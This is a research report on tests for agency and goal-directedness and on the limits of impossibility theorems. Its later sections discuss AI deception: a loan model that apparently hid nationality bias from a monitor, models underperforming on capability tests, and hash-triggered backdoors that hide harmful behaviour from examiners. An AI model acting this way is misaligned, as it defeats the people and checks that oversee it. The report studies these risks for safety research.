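The procedure provably finds every decision and every goal, and nothing else, under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, and another is that only decisions have mechanisms that adapt in the way described above. The proof therefore assumes that nothing except an agent can pass the test, so it can show that the procedure applies the definition correctly but not that the definition is right. When the assumptions fail, the procedure can make mistakes, such as treating a human and a robot that share the same goal as a single agent.

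### Beliefs that update correctly

Both of these tests treat the system as a box with inputs and outputs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require a complete description of what is inside it: the machine's internal states, how each input changes them, and which output each state produces. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to act well without seeing the full state of the world.)

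The observer proposes an imaginary world with rewards and a hidden state, and a translation of each internal state of the machine into a belief about the hidden state. Biehl and Virgo call the machine, together with this interpretation, an agent if each input changes the belief exactly as Bayes' rule requires and each output is the best action given the belief.

One example is a machine that stores a number m between 0 and 1. It takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. In the imaginary world, the hidden state is either 1 or 2, and m is the probability that it is 1.

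Suppose m is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. The imaginary world will then be in state 1 with probability 0.45. It also sends a signal, which is "1" in 90% of cases if the state is 1 and in 40% of cases if the state is 2. If the machine receives a "1", Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine does not calculate this. It follows a fixed formula that contains nothing about hidden states:

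new m = 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60)

For m = 0.5, the formula also gives 0.648. The two results agree in every other case too, so the machine passes the first check. It passes the second because the best action in the imaginary world changes at 0.1188.

The beliefs have to be consistent but not true, so a machine can pass even if the real world is nothing like the imaginary one. A machine that only approximates Bayes' rule fails, and presumably every animal does too. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these conditions for precision rather than realism.

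The test is also too easy to pass if the observer may propose any world at all. For any machine that does not behave randomly, the observer can propose that the hidden state is a copy of the machine's own internal state, that the machine is always certain of it, and that the world rewards the machine for whatever it does in that state. This interpretation is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy decomposition again, and it passes both checks for a thermostat as easily as for a chess computer. The test is informative only if the observer has an independent reason for choosing a particular world.

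### A score for a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly a system pursues a goal rather than whether it is an agent. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is based on Dennett's idea that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict what the system does.

In their simplest example, a mouse knows whether the cheese is to its left or its right and goes one way or the other. The observer proposes a goal, here a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfect, the observer considers every level of success it could have, and for each level assumes that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice between two moves, this gives

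P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

The number β measures competence. It is 0 for a mouse that moves at random, and it grows without limit as the mouse approaches perfection. The observer finds the β that predicts the real mouse best, and compares its predictions with random guessing:

score = average log P(the mouse's move) − log(1/2)

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best β is log 3, which makes the predicted probability 0.9. The average log-probability is then 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325. Subtracting log(1/2) = −0.693 gives a score of 0.368 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

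| Mouse | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 50% of the time | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| Always goes left, wherever the cheese is | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because the goal of getting cheese does not help predict what it does.

The score can be read as the average evidence that each choice provides. If a mouse goes towards the cheese in 18 of 20 trials, the hypothesis that it does so 90% of the time fits the results about 1,600 times as well as the hypothesis that it moves at random.

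A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10% of the time gets the same score as one that goes towards it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance. But the observer would then assume that a mouse which keeps missing the cheese is not trying to get it. This assumption is usually sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann said that observation cannot supply normative assumptions of this kind.

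The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, so scores for different tasks are hard to compare. The score also falls as a goal gets easier. MacDermott and colleagues tested programs that cross a small grid along the edge of a cliff. A program that took the best route to a single target square scored 37.8. When they widened the target to two, three or four squares, the best programs scored between 16.8 and 21.4, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

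If the observer does not know the goal, the method can search for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. The observer still has to choose which variables the goal may concern. If these include the system's own actions, every system that does not behave randomly gets the highest possible score, because it can always have the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would not be very insightful. If the observer leaves out the variable the goal actually concerns, the score can be misleadingly low. They therefore say that a low score is a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that there is none.

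MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids one weakness of Kenton and colleagues' procedure. A causal model of the same mouse can include or omit separate variables for the mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only when the model includes them. The measure gives the same score either way. But it covers only situations in which the observer has seen the system, which is the limitation Shah found in the intentional stance, whereas Kenton and colleagues deliberately create new situations.

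### Rules that change with experience

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a less ambitious test in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. It checks for a condition that any agent must meet but that some non-agents may also meet, so it can show that a system isn't an agent but not that it is one.

They divide systems into three classes according to how they handle information.

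- A Class I system has no memory and simply passes its input on, perhaps scaled up or down and with some noise. A simple reflex is an example.
- A Class II system transforms its input and may remember earlier inputs, but always by the same rule.
- A Class III system changes its rule in response to its own past activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents. Kagan and colleagues think this criterion is better than judging by behaviour, since two systems can behave alike for very different reasons.

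The boundaries between the classes are less clear than they seem. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I, but their description of that class seems to require that we can work out a room's temperature from the fact that its heater is on, which we can't. They also list a type of on/off thermostat under Class II.

The important boundary, between Class II and Class III, depends on what counts as a rule. Suppose a thermostat learns when its owner gets up and raises its threshold in time. If the threshold is part of the rule, the rule has changed and the thermostat is in Class III. But the threshold could also be treated as a number in memory, with a fixed rule for using and updating it, which would put the thermostat in Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because it makes agency a property of a perspective instead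 of the system. But their own test seems to require a similar choice about what counts as part of the rule.

The five tests do not agree about an ordinary thermostat.

| Test | Is an ordinary thermostat an agent? |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline, because "keep the room warm" is about as simple as the switching rule |
| Kenton and colleagues | No, but the thermostat and its designers together are |
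| Biehl and Virgo | Yes, if the observer may propose any imaginary world |
| MacDermott and colleagues | To some degree, if the observer measures the room's temperature |
| Kagan and colleagues | No, because its rule never changes |

These verdicts are consistent because "agent" means something different in each row. Kenton and colleagues' test is better suited to finding out whether the thermostat will work with a new heater, and Orseau and colleagues' to finding the shortest way to predict when the heater will come on.

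### What a capable agent has to know

If an observer knows that a system is good at reaching goals, they can recover a model of its environment from its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the policy of any sufficiently capable agent contains an accurate model of this kind, and they show how to extract it.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer", and chooses its actions accordingly. Its environment has a finite number of states, every state can lead to every other, and the probabilities of moving between them are fixed. The agent can see which state it is in. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n steps, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve.

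Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. An observer who knows only the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.3, δ is 0.1, and the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. Making the goals four times as long roughly halves this maximum error.

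The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. For example, a robot might be in a building where pressing a button opens a jammed door with some unknown probability. The observer gives it the goal of either turning left now and then having the door open at most k times in the next 100 presses, or turning right now and having it open more than k times. A competent robot will turn towards whichever outcome is more likely. If k is 0, it should turn right, since the door will almost certainly open at least once. The observer then asks about k = 1, k = 2 and so on. If the robot switches to turning left at around k = 30, the door opens about 30% of the time. The observer learns this from the robot's first turns, without anyone pressing the button.

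Richens and colleagues also found that the method can recover accurate models from agents that fall well short of the theorem's standard of competence. But they proved that nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that is good only at goals it can reach in one step. Even a very capable agent may know little about rare events, because they hardly affect its success.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state and to agents that sometimes choose at random. For random agents, δ has to be below 1/2. Otherwise, a robot could toss a coin to choose between the two bets and then do its best to win the one it had chosen. It would always be at least half as successful as the best policy, but its first turn would reveal nothing about the door. The paper also shows that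 the agent has to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing counterpart to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their result derives a world model from a policy and a goal. It is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the observer supplies the goals. It cannot show what an ant wants, because nobody can give an ant instructions, and it cannot show whether an obedient robot has aims of its own.

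Richens and colleagues' theorem also shows less about the inside of an agent than their paper's title may suggest. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" for many different things, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing such a model. A huge table listing the right move for every goal would contain a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because an observer could calculate the probabilities from it. Adlam and colleagues cite the theorem to support the idea that sophisticated agents deliberate with an internal model, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the agent ever consults it.

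### The cheese, the stone and the black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of its argument uses variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example.

In one variation there is no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But the formula gives such a mouse a score of 0, because the goal predicts its movements no better than guessing. They acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true but a weak objection to the definition, because watching a mouse can't show whether it likes cheese when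 there is no cheese.

They next replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese, but accept that this case alone does not refute the measure. The stone can do only one thing, so its highest possible score is log 1 = 0.

The third variation replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this proof applies to the black hole, since one could draw a causal diagram in which the mouse's moves do affect where it ends up. The score is still 0, because if every policy leads to the same utility, the most random policy with that utility is pure guessing, and the definition compares guessing with itself. The score would change only if the observer counted falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes. A mouse that always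 went left could then score highly for wanting to fall in from whichever side going left leads to. So Rajcic and Søgaard are correct that the result depends on how someone models the situation, but the observer can state that modelling choice openly.

Their case with two mice is more troublesome. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other, and both want to get there first. What each mouse should do depends on what the other will do, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MacDermott and colleagues' method does not allow. Using separate variables for each moment removes the loop, since a mouse can react only to what the other has already done. One can also treat the other mouse's habits as part of the environment. But if one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first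 mouse expects the second to think. Methods exist for finding stable strategies in such games, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this limits the measure in practice, particularly for AI systems that deal with people and with one another.

The other main objection is that a goal can be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it may want to keep the cheese from other mice. An experimenter can distinguish some of these goals by offering different cheese or a different food. But one can always add another detail to the description, so no series of experiments can distinguish all the possible goals.

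MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one. A mouse that wants to eat the cheese at noon therefore seems at least as eager to be beside it a minute before. Kenton and colleagues can tell the two goals apart by breaking the link between being beside the cheese and eating it. Their method does not help when no available experiment can separate two goals, but an observer may not need to separate them. An engineer who worries that a language model will block access to its own server (Rajcic and Søgaard's example) needs to know whether it will do so in circumstances that could arise, and she can leave the finer details of its motives open.

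Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks sorting points into groups. They then trained another program to tell from a network's raw internal numbers which task it had learned, but this program did no better than chance. The result is a useful warning, since many different sets of numbers can perform the same task. But sorting points is hardly a goal in the ordinary sense, and they accept that a different kind of program might have succeeded.

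Rajcic and Søgaard regard a score as a statement about how well a formal model fits a system, and they are willing to accept such scores as useful tools if researchers make the assumptions clear. MacDermott and colleagues say something similar about their own measure. The two groups disagree mainly about what to do next, since Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations than try to measure the systems' goals.

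### Language models

A system may have a low success rate because it is not trying or because it is not able, and a test of language models has to distinguish the two. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025. Everitt's team first measures a model's relevant abilities in controlled conditions. They then work out how well a model with those abilities would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare this with the model's actual performance.

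Suppose a model succeeds at the first stage of a two-stage task 90% of the time and at the second 80% of the time when researchers test the stages separately. If it tried equally hard on the whole task, it should succeed about 72% of the time. If it succeeds only 36% of the time, something other than a lack of ability is probably holding it back. As in Richens and colleagues' theorem, the researchers choose the goal. The method can show that a model is not fully pursuing the task it was given, but not what, if anything, it is pursuing instead. It also assumes that the model tries its best when researchers measure its abilities, which a deceptive model might not do.

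It is much harder to find out whether a language model has a goal that nobody gave it. This problem arises in testing programs meant to detect when an AI is deliberately deceiving people. Such a test needs examples of AI systems that are definitely deceiving someone and of systems that are definitely honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have these examples, because labelling them requires claims about what a model believes and wants.

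A stick insect deceives birds, but it has no plan to do so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may simply have learned that whining opens doors. One could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical. The same question arises for a language model that researchers trained to assess loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing critically about some nationalities without representing why. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

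People who observe dogs know roughly what dogs need, how they evolved, and which behaviour is instinctive and which is learned. Much of this knowledge has no clear equivalent for a language model. Smith and colleagues note, for instance, that one could call all of a model's behaviour instinctive or all of it learned, since there is no obvious division between the parts of its training. Models also play characters very readily. If a researcher tells a model that it is a dishonest salesman and it then lies to a customer, it may be deceiving someone or following instructions in a story.

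Researchers have one advantage over people who study dogs, because they can run the same model many times with a single detail of the situation changed. Applying Kenton and colleagues' definition requires this kind of experiment. But Smith and colleagues found that changing the prompt can alter what a model seems to believe. A model that gives different answers to two prompts may therefore be lying in one case or sincere in both. They conclude that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that in the worst case there may be no single right answer.

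## What a theorem about all possible systems says about actual ones

In the comments under *The Intentional Agency Experiment*, Gietelink Oldenziel called the result Worley had linked a "partial" no-go theorem and doubted that a fully general one would follow. They differ mainly over how much a theorem about all possible systems implies about the systems people actually encounter. Computer scientists and physicists have debated similar questions about their own theorems in much more detail.

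### Guessing labels nobody has seen

Worley's phrase "NFL theorem" comes from machine learning. Suppose a program has to label objects after seeing the correct labels for some of them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states the no free lunch (NFL) theorem for this task. If every way of labelling the objects is equally likely, every method has the same expected error rate on the objects whose labels it has not seen. With k possible labels, that rate is (k − 1)/k, or one half for yes-or-no labels.

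For example, a program has to classify five newly discovered animals by whether they hunt. It is given data showing that the first three do, and has to predict whether each of the other two does. The table shows how many mistakes each of three methods makes in each of the four possible cases.

| Truth about the last two | Guess yes, yes | Guess no, no | Guess yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt | 0 | 2 | 1 |
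| Only the fourth hunts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the fifth hunts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither hunts | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method averages one mistake in two guesses. Continuing the pattern of the first three animals works no better than betting against it, because when all the cases count equally, the known labels give no information about the unknown ones. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who reasoned this way after a thousand years of blue skies would think a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

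A prior that favours simple patterns changes the result. Suppose "all five hunt" is eight times as likely as each of the other three cases, so it has a probability of 8/11 and the others have 1/11 each. Guessing "yes" twice is then wrong 18% of the time on average, compared with 82% for guessing "no" twice.

Lattimore and Hutter use a prior based on the length of the shortest program that produces the labels. They prove that under this prior some method predicts the labels better than chance, but they call the result extremely weak because the advantage may be tiny. Some other uneven priors don't help, because their symmetries leave all methods equal.

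Which examples a learner sees matters too. Suppose the objects are the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight, all labelled 0, will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. If it sees about half the strings, chosen at random, it will probably find the rule. People learn to recognise agents almost entirely from animals and one another, which is more like seeing the first eight strings than a random half.

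### Structure in real data

Almost all possible labellings have no pattern. Of all the ways to answer yes or no about 1,000 objects, fewer than one in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list of answers. The no free lunch theorem averages over all possible labellings, so it averages almost entirely over noise.

Real data are highly structured. For example, natural images have a hierarchical structure, and human chess moves obey the rules of chess (Guerzhoy, 2024, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*). Every learning program also has an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Researchers believe that convolutional neural networks learn to recognise images easily because their bias suits natural images.

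Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* makes a similar point about computation. Problems that are very hard in the worst case often have real-life regularities that make them easier, or have good approximate solutions. Arbital adds that some such theorems do matter in the real world, so one has to check each case.

Guerzhoy accepts David Hume's view that learning from experience works only because of how our universe happens to be. A sceptic can object that this makes the prior an unproved assumption, but proofs need assumptions too. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare the role of a prior in learning from experience to that of axioms in deduction. Having axioms is no reason to reject geometry, although one can reasonably ask whether they are true of the space we live in.

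### Von Neumann and the hidden variables

For decades, physicists misjudged how much one impossibility proof ruled out. Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of each possible result of a measurement. A *hidden variable* is an additional fact that would determine the result in advance, as the exact way someone tosses a coin determines how it lands. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that hidden variables could not underlie quantum mechanics. The physicist John Bell read about the proof as a student, in a book by Max Born, and set the question aside.

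In 1952, David Bohm published a theory with hidden variables that made the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Bell (1982), in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, recalls that he "saw the impossible done". In Bohm's theory, a particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. Only the particle's starting position is random. Louis de Broglie had proposed the essential idea in 1927, five years before von Neumann's proof.

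One of von Neumann's assumptions had to be wrong for hidden variables. The faulty one concerns quantities that nobody can measure together, such as an electron's spin in two directions at right angles, x and y. In suitable units, measuring the spin in any direction gives either +1/2 or −1/2. For the direction halfway between x and y, quantum mechanics implies that

average diagonal spin = (average x spin + average y spin) / √2

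Von Neumann assumed that this rule also holds when hidden variables fix every result. Each average is then a single result, +1/2 or −1/2. The right-hand side can then only be 0.71, 0 or −0.71, while the left-hand side must be 0.5 or −0.5. No hidden variables can satisfy the rule, so von Neumann concluded that none exist.

Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, replied that the rule has to hold only on average. In a beam of electrons that all give +1/2 in the x direction, half give +1/2 in the y direction and half give −1/2, for an average of 0. In the diagonal direction, about 85% give +1/2 and 15% give −1/2, for an average of 0.35. These averages satisfy the rule, since 0.5/√2 is 0.35, but the values for any single electron do not.

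There was little reason to expect single electrons to obey it, because measuring the diagonal spin requires a magnet at a different angle and so is a separate experiment, not a combination of the other two. Bell also described a simple model in which one hidden number determines the result of every spin measurement on a particle and the averages are still correct.

The mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann had published the same criticism in 1935. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored it for nearly thirty years.

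The philosophers Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks still defend von Neumann, arguing that his rule merely defines what it means to add quantities that nobody can measure together, and that a definition cannot be false. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, answer that von Neumann's other assumptions already define such sums. The rule is therefore a real restriction, and physicists can drop it for hidden variables without changing quantum mechanics.

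Bell proved an improved version of von Neumann's theorem, then showed that this version also relied on a questionable assumption, that the result of a measurement does not depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. But he thought that the theorems about local causality retained some significance. They rule out hidden variables only if distant events cannot influence each other instantly, so Bohm's theory, which allows such influences, is not a counterexample. Even so, Bell sympathised with anyone who suspects that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination".

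Gietelink Oldenziel's remark that humans can discern agency resembles an appeal to Bohm's theory, since both offer an example of something supposedly impossible. But Bohm wrote down equations, so other physicists could find out exactly which assumption his theory violated, whereas people who recognise an ant as an agent cannot write down how they do it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also differs from von Neumann's because they state which kind of assumption would avoid its conclusion.

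### What no-go theorems are good for

Dardashti concludes from cases like von Neumann's that scientists should at first treat a no-go theorem as a "go theorem", a guide to how they might still reach the goal. In 1981, for example, Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that physicists could not simulate neutrinos on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for space. Others later avoided this result by adding a dimension to the lattice. If every attempt to replace an assumption fails, physicists have more reason to think the goal is impossible. Until then, Dardashti considers no-go theorems excellent for developing theories but an unreliable reason to stop a research programme.

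Worley took almost the opposite attitude and asked for a proof that the experiment could work. He explained in the comments that the model seemed to lack an assumption connecting choices to goals, and that he expected an impossibility theorem to rule out the experiment. In his 2018 paper on AI alignment, he argued more generally for caution, on the grounds that it is worse to pursue research that unexpectedly fails than to ignore research that would have worked. Failure can do more harm in AI safety than in most of physics, because an engineer who trusts a faulty test of an AI's goals may release a dangerous system, while a physicist who pursues a hopeless theory wastes a few years. This is a good reason not to rely on a test too early, but a weaker reason not to work on one, unless people are likely to rely on it as soon as it exists.

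Dardashti's advice applies less directly to purely mathematical theorems. No cleverer program will get round Turing's proof about halting, but people can change their goals. *what good are impossibility results* quotes the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who wrote in 1989 that developers often keep working on something after it has been proved impossible, not necessarily from obstinacy but because their goals are flexible. *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009) gives the example of Terminator, a Microsoft project that has been successful at finding out whether real-world programs can hang, and that does not need to work on every program to be useful.

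### Dr. Ingenia's perfect data

A more recent dispute is over an impossibility proof about AI itself. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that creating human-like intelligence by machine learning is intractable, meaning it is possible in principle but would take an unmanageable amount of computation.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has a perfect source of data that pairs situations with what a human did in each. Dr. Ingenia also has free access to any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program of limited length that chooses a response a human could give in the situation noticeably more often than chance would. They prove that this task is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists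 believe that some of these have none.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which was already known to be intractable. The problem supplies a source of examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer. Either a short program predicts every answer, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. A learning method that worked on every source would solve this problem. It could be run on the examples, and the resulting program could be tested on new ones. If that program beat chance, it would show that a short program predicts every answer. So if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, no fast learning method works on every source.

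Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They also say that the performance of present systems cannot scale up to human level. AI progress since 2024 is strong evidence against the second claim, but Guerzhoy objects to the proof itself.

Guerzhoy points out that the proof requires a method that works on every source of data from which a computer can efficiently draw examples, while Dr. Ingenia needs one that works only on human behaviour. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labelled photographs in ImageNet" would leave the mathematics unchanged and prove that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet programs have been learning to do so since 2012. The same argument would even rule out learning which images are brighter than average grey, which is a trivial task.

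Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, the problem of finding values of true and false that meet a list of conditions. The general problem is NP-complete, but if each condition involves only two variables, a computer can solve the problem quickly. So someone who claims that a particular list is hard has to show something about that list.

Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, since people can carry out almost any procedure. For instance, no learner could predict the messages of someone who enciphers them with a secret list of random digits. Guerzhoy replies that such cases are uninteresting and that it is far from obvious that people can execute any algorithm in their heads. People usually do long calculations on paper, and a learner that saw the intermediate steps would have an easier task. Guerzhoy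 claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that learning human-like intelligence is intractable.

This reply to van Rooij and colleagues would not work against Armstrong and Mindermann. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that any fast learner fails on some source of data, which may be nothing like human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds for each individual policy, including that of a real ant, however orderly it is. Structure in the ant's behaviour helps an observer predict what it will do at the next stone, but not choose between two accounts of its goals that imply the same behaviour at every stone.

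### The theorem that Worley's guess would need

None of the theorems discussed so far covers every theory of agency. The following attempt to state one that does is original to this report.

Let a theory of agency divide systems into agents and non-agents. Let the evidence be everything that a test may take into account, such as a system's behaviour so far, its whole policy or its code. A test gives one answer for each possible body of evidence. Then:

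*A test that is right about every system exists if and only if no two systems match in all the evidence while one is an agent and the other is not.*

The proof is short. As with the behavioural tests discussed earlier, any test gives a matching pair the same answer and so is wrong about one of them. If no such pair exists, all the systems that match a given body of evidence are agents or none of them is, so the test can give whichever answer is correct for them. (Such a test exists as a mathematical rule, though Rice's theorem may prevent any algorithm from carrying it out.)

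A fully general no-go theorem would have to show that a pair exists for every theory and every kind of evidence. The first row of this table is a counterexample to that claim.

| According to the theory, an agent is a system that | Evidence | A pair that defeats every test |
|---|---|---|
| Tries another route when one is blocked | Whole policy | None |
| Tries another route when one is blocked | Behaviour so far | Two ants that have never met a stone, only one of which would go round it |
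| Consults an internal map | Whole policy | Two robots that always move alike, one using a map and one a table of moves |
| Consults an internal map | Whole policy and code | None |
| Has a designer or evolved by natural selection | Complete physical description of its present state | Two identical mechanical ants, one from a workshop and one that fell together by chance |

When the evidence leaves out something the theory requires, it is easy to find two systems that produce the same evidence even though only one is an agent according to the theory. But such a pair proves only that no test based on that evidence can be right about every system. Suppose 1,000 robots behave identically in every situation, and 990 of them use maps. If the theory counts only map users as agents, a test that classifies every robot as an agent is right about 990 of them. If only 500 use maps, every behavioural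 test is wrong about half of the robots. The no free lunch theorem describes a situation like this second case, because each labelling is as likely as another that differs from it only in the label to be guessed.

How often a test must fail therefore depends on how common the imitations are, and a theorem about possible systems contains no information about that. The pairs rule out only certainty without a prior.

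Worley could object that nobody knows the prior. A weather forecaster can correct a bad prior by watching the weather, but watching the robots for longer will never reveal how many use maps. This objection is sound if behaviour is the only evidence, but an engineer who can open 50 of the robots and look for maps can estimate the proportion quite well.

One can keep adding evidence in this way until it includes the system's body, code, history and surroundings. Two systems that match in all of this could differ in agency only if agency did not depend on any physical fact, and few theories of agency are compatible with that.

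People who know every physical fact about a thermostat can still disagree about whether it is an agent. Their dispute is about which theory of agency is right, and a test for agency has to be based on one. Worley's guess is most plausible here, since some assumption about what counts as an agent, or as wanting something, has to come from outside the evidence. But this does not make it impossible to implement a theory of agency, because the theory already includes such an assumption.

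The argument also holds if agency is a matter of degree, as Gietelink Oldenziel thought. If the evidence about two systems is identical but their true scores are 0.2 and 0.8, any test will be off by at least 0.3 for one of them.

### What could settle the remaining disputes

Researchers still disagree about where the assumptions behind judgements of agency come from. Experiments with newborns can show which assumptions people start with, but not whether they are true. Working out the whole policy of a very simple animal or program might provide evidence on whether a preference for simplicity could replace those assumptions. If the shortest known description of that policy contained a distinct goal and a distinct way of pursuing it, Kokotajlo's suggestion would look more plausible. This would still not distinguish the goal from its opposite. To do that, someone would have to prove that sensible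 planners are simpler than their negations under some measure of simplicity, and justify the measure without already assuming that the sensible planners are right.

People also dispute whether brains and code count as evidence. Vaniver thought that people rule out a floating rock by noticing that it has no machinery for floating. An experiment could test how much knowing a system's machinery helps people predict its behavior. One group would see only how unfamiliar programs behave, another would also see their code, and both would predict what the programs do in new situations. If the second group did much better, code would be good evidence of what a system would do, which is what most theories of agency are about.

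No experiment comparing two identical mechanical ants with different origins could show that origin matters in itself, because the ants will behave identically in identical circumstances. Anyone who says that only one of them is an agent has to argue from a theory of agency rather than from the experiment. Origins can still be useful evidence when the machinery is too complicated to understand. Someone who knows that a company trained a program to sell insurance has a good idea of which goals to look for.

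It is also unclear how well people's judgements extend to unfamiliar minds. Researchers could build systems that pursue known goals in very unfamiliar ways and ask people who have not seen the design to identify the goals. Poor results would suggest that people are like Lattimore and Hutter's learner, which saw only strings that began with 0. Good results would be less conclusive, because a system whose goal everyone agrees on is likely to be much simpler than the minds that cause concern.

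Deceptive minds are a further difficulty because they can choose what evidence examiners see. Suppose 10 of 1,000 programs have hidden aims and know how the examiners will test them. If all 1,000 pass, the chance that any given program has a hidden aim is still 1%. To find out how serious this is in practice, one team could give programs hidden aims and another could try to discover them, and they could repeat the exercise as the programs become more capable. The first team would need to make sure that its programs had those aims.

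Proofs could support either side. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A program could use one to behave badly only when the hash of its input matches a stored number. An examiner reading the code would see this check but could not work out which input triggers the bad behaviour. A proof that capable systems can hide their aims this way without leaving even a visible check would support Worley's pessimism, while a proof that concealment always requires measurable extra memory or time would give examiners something to look for.
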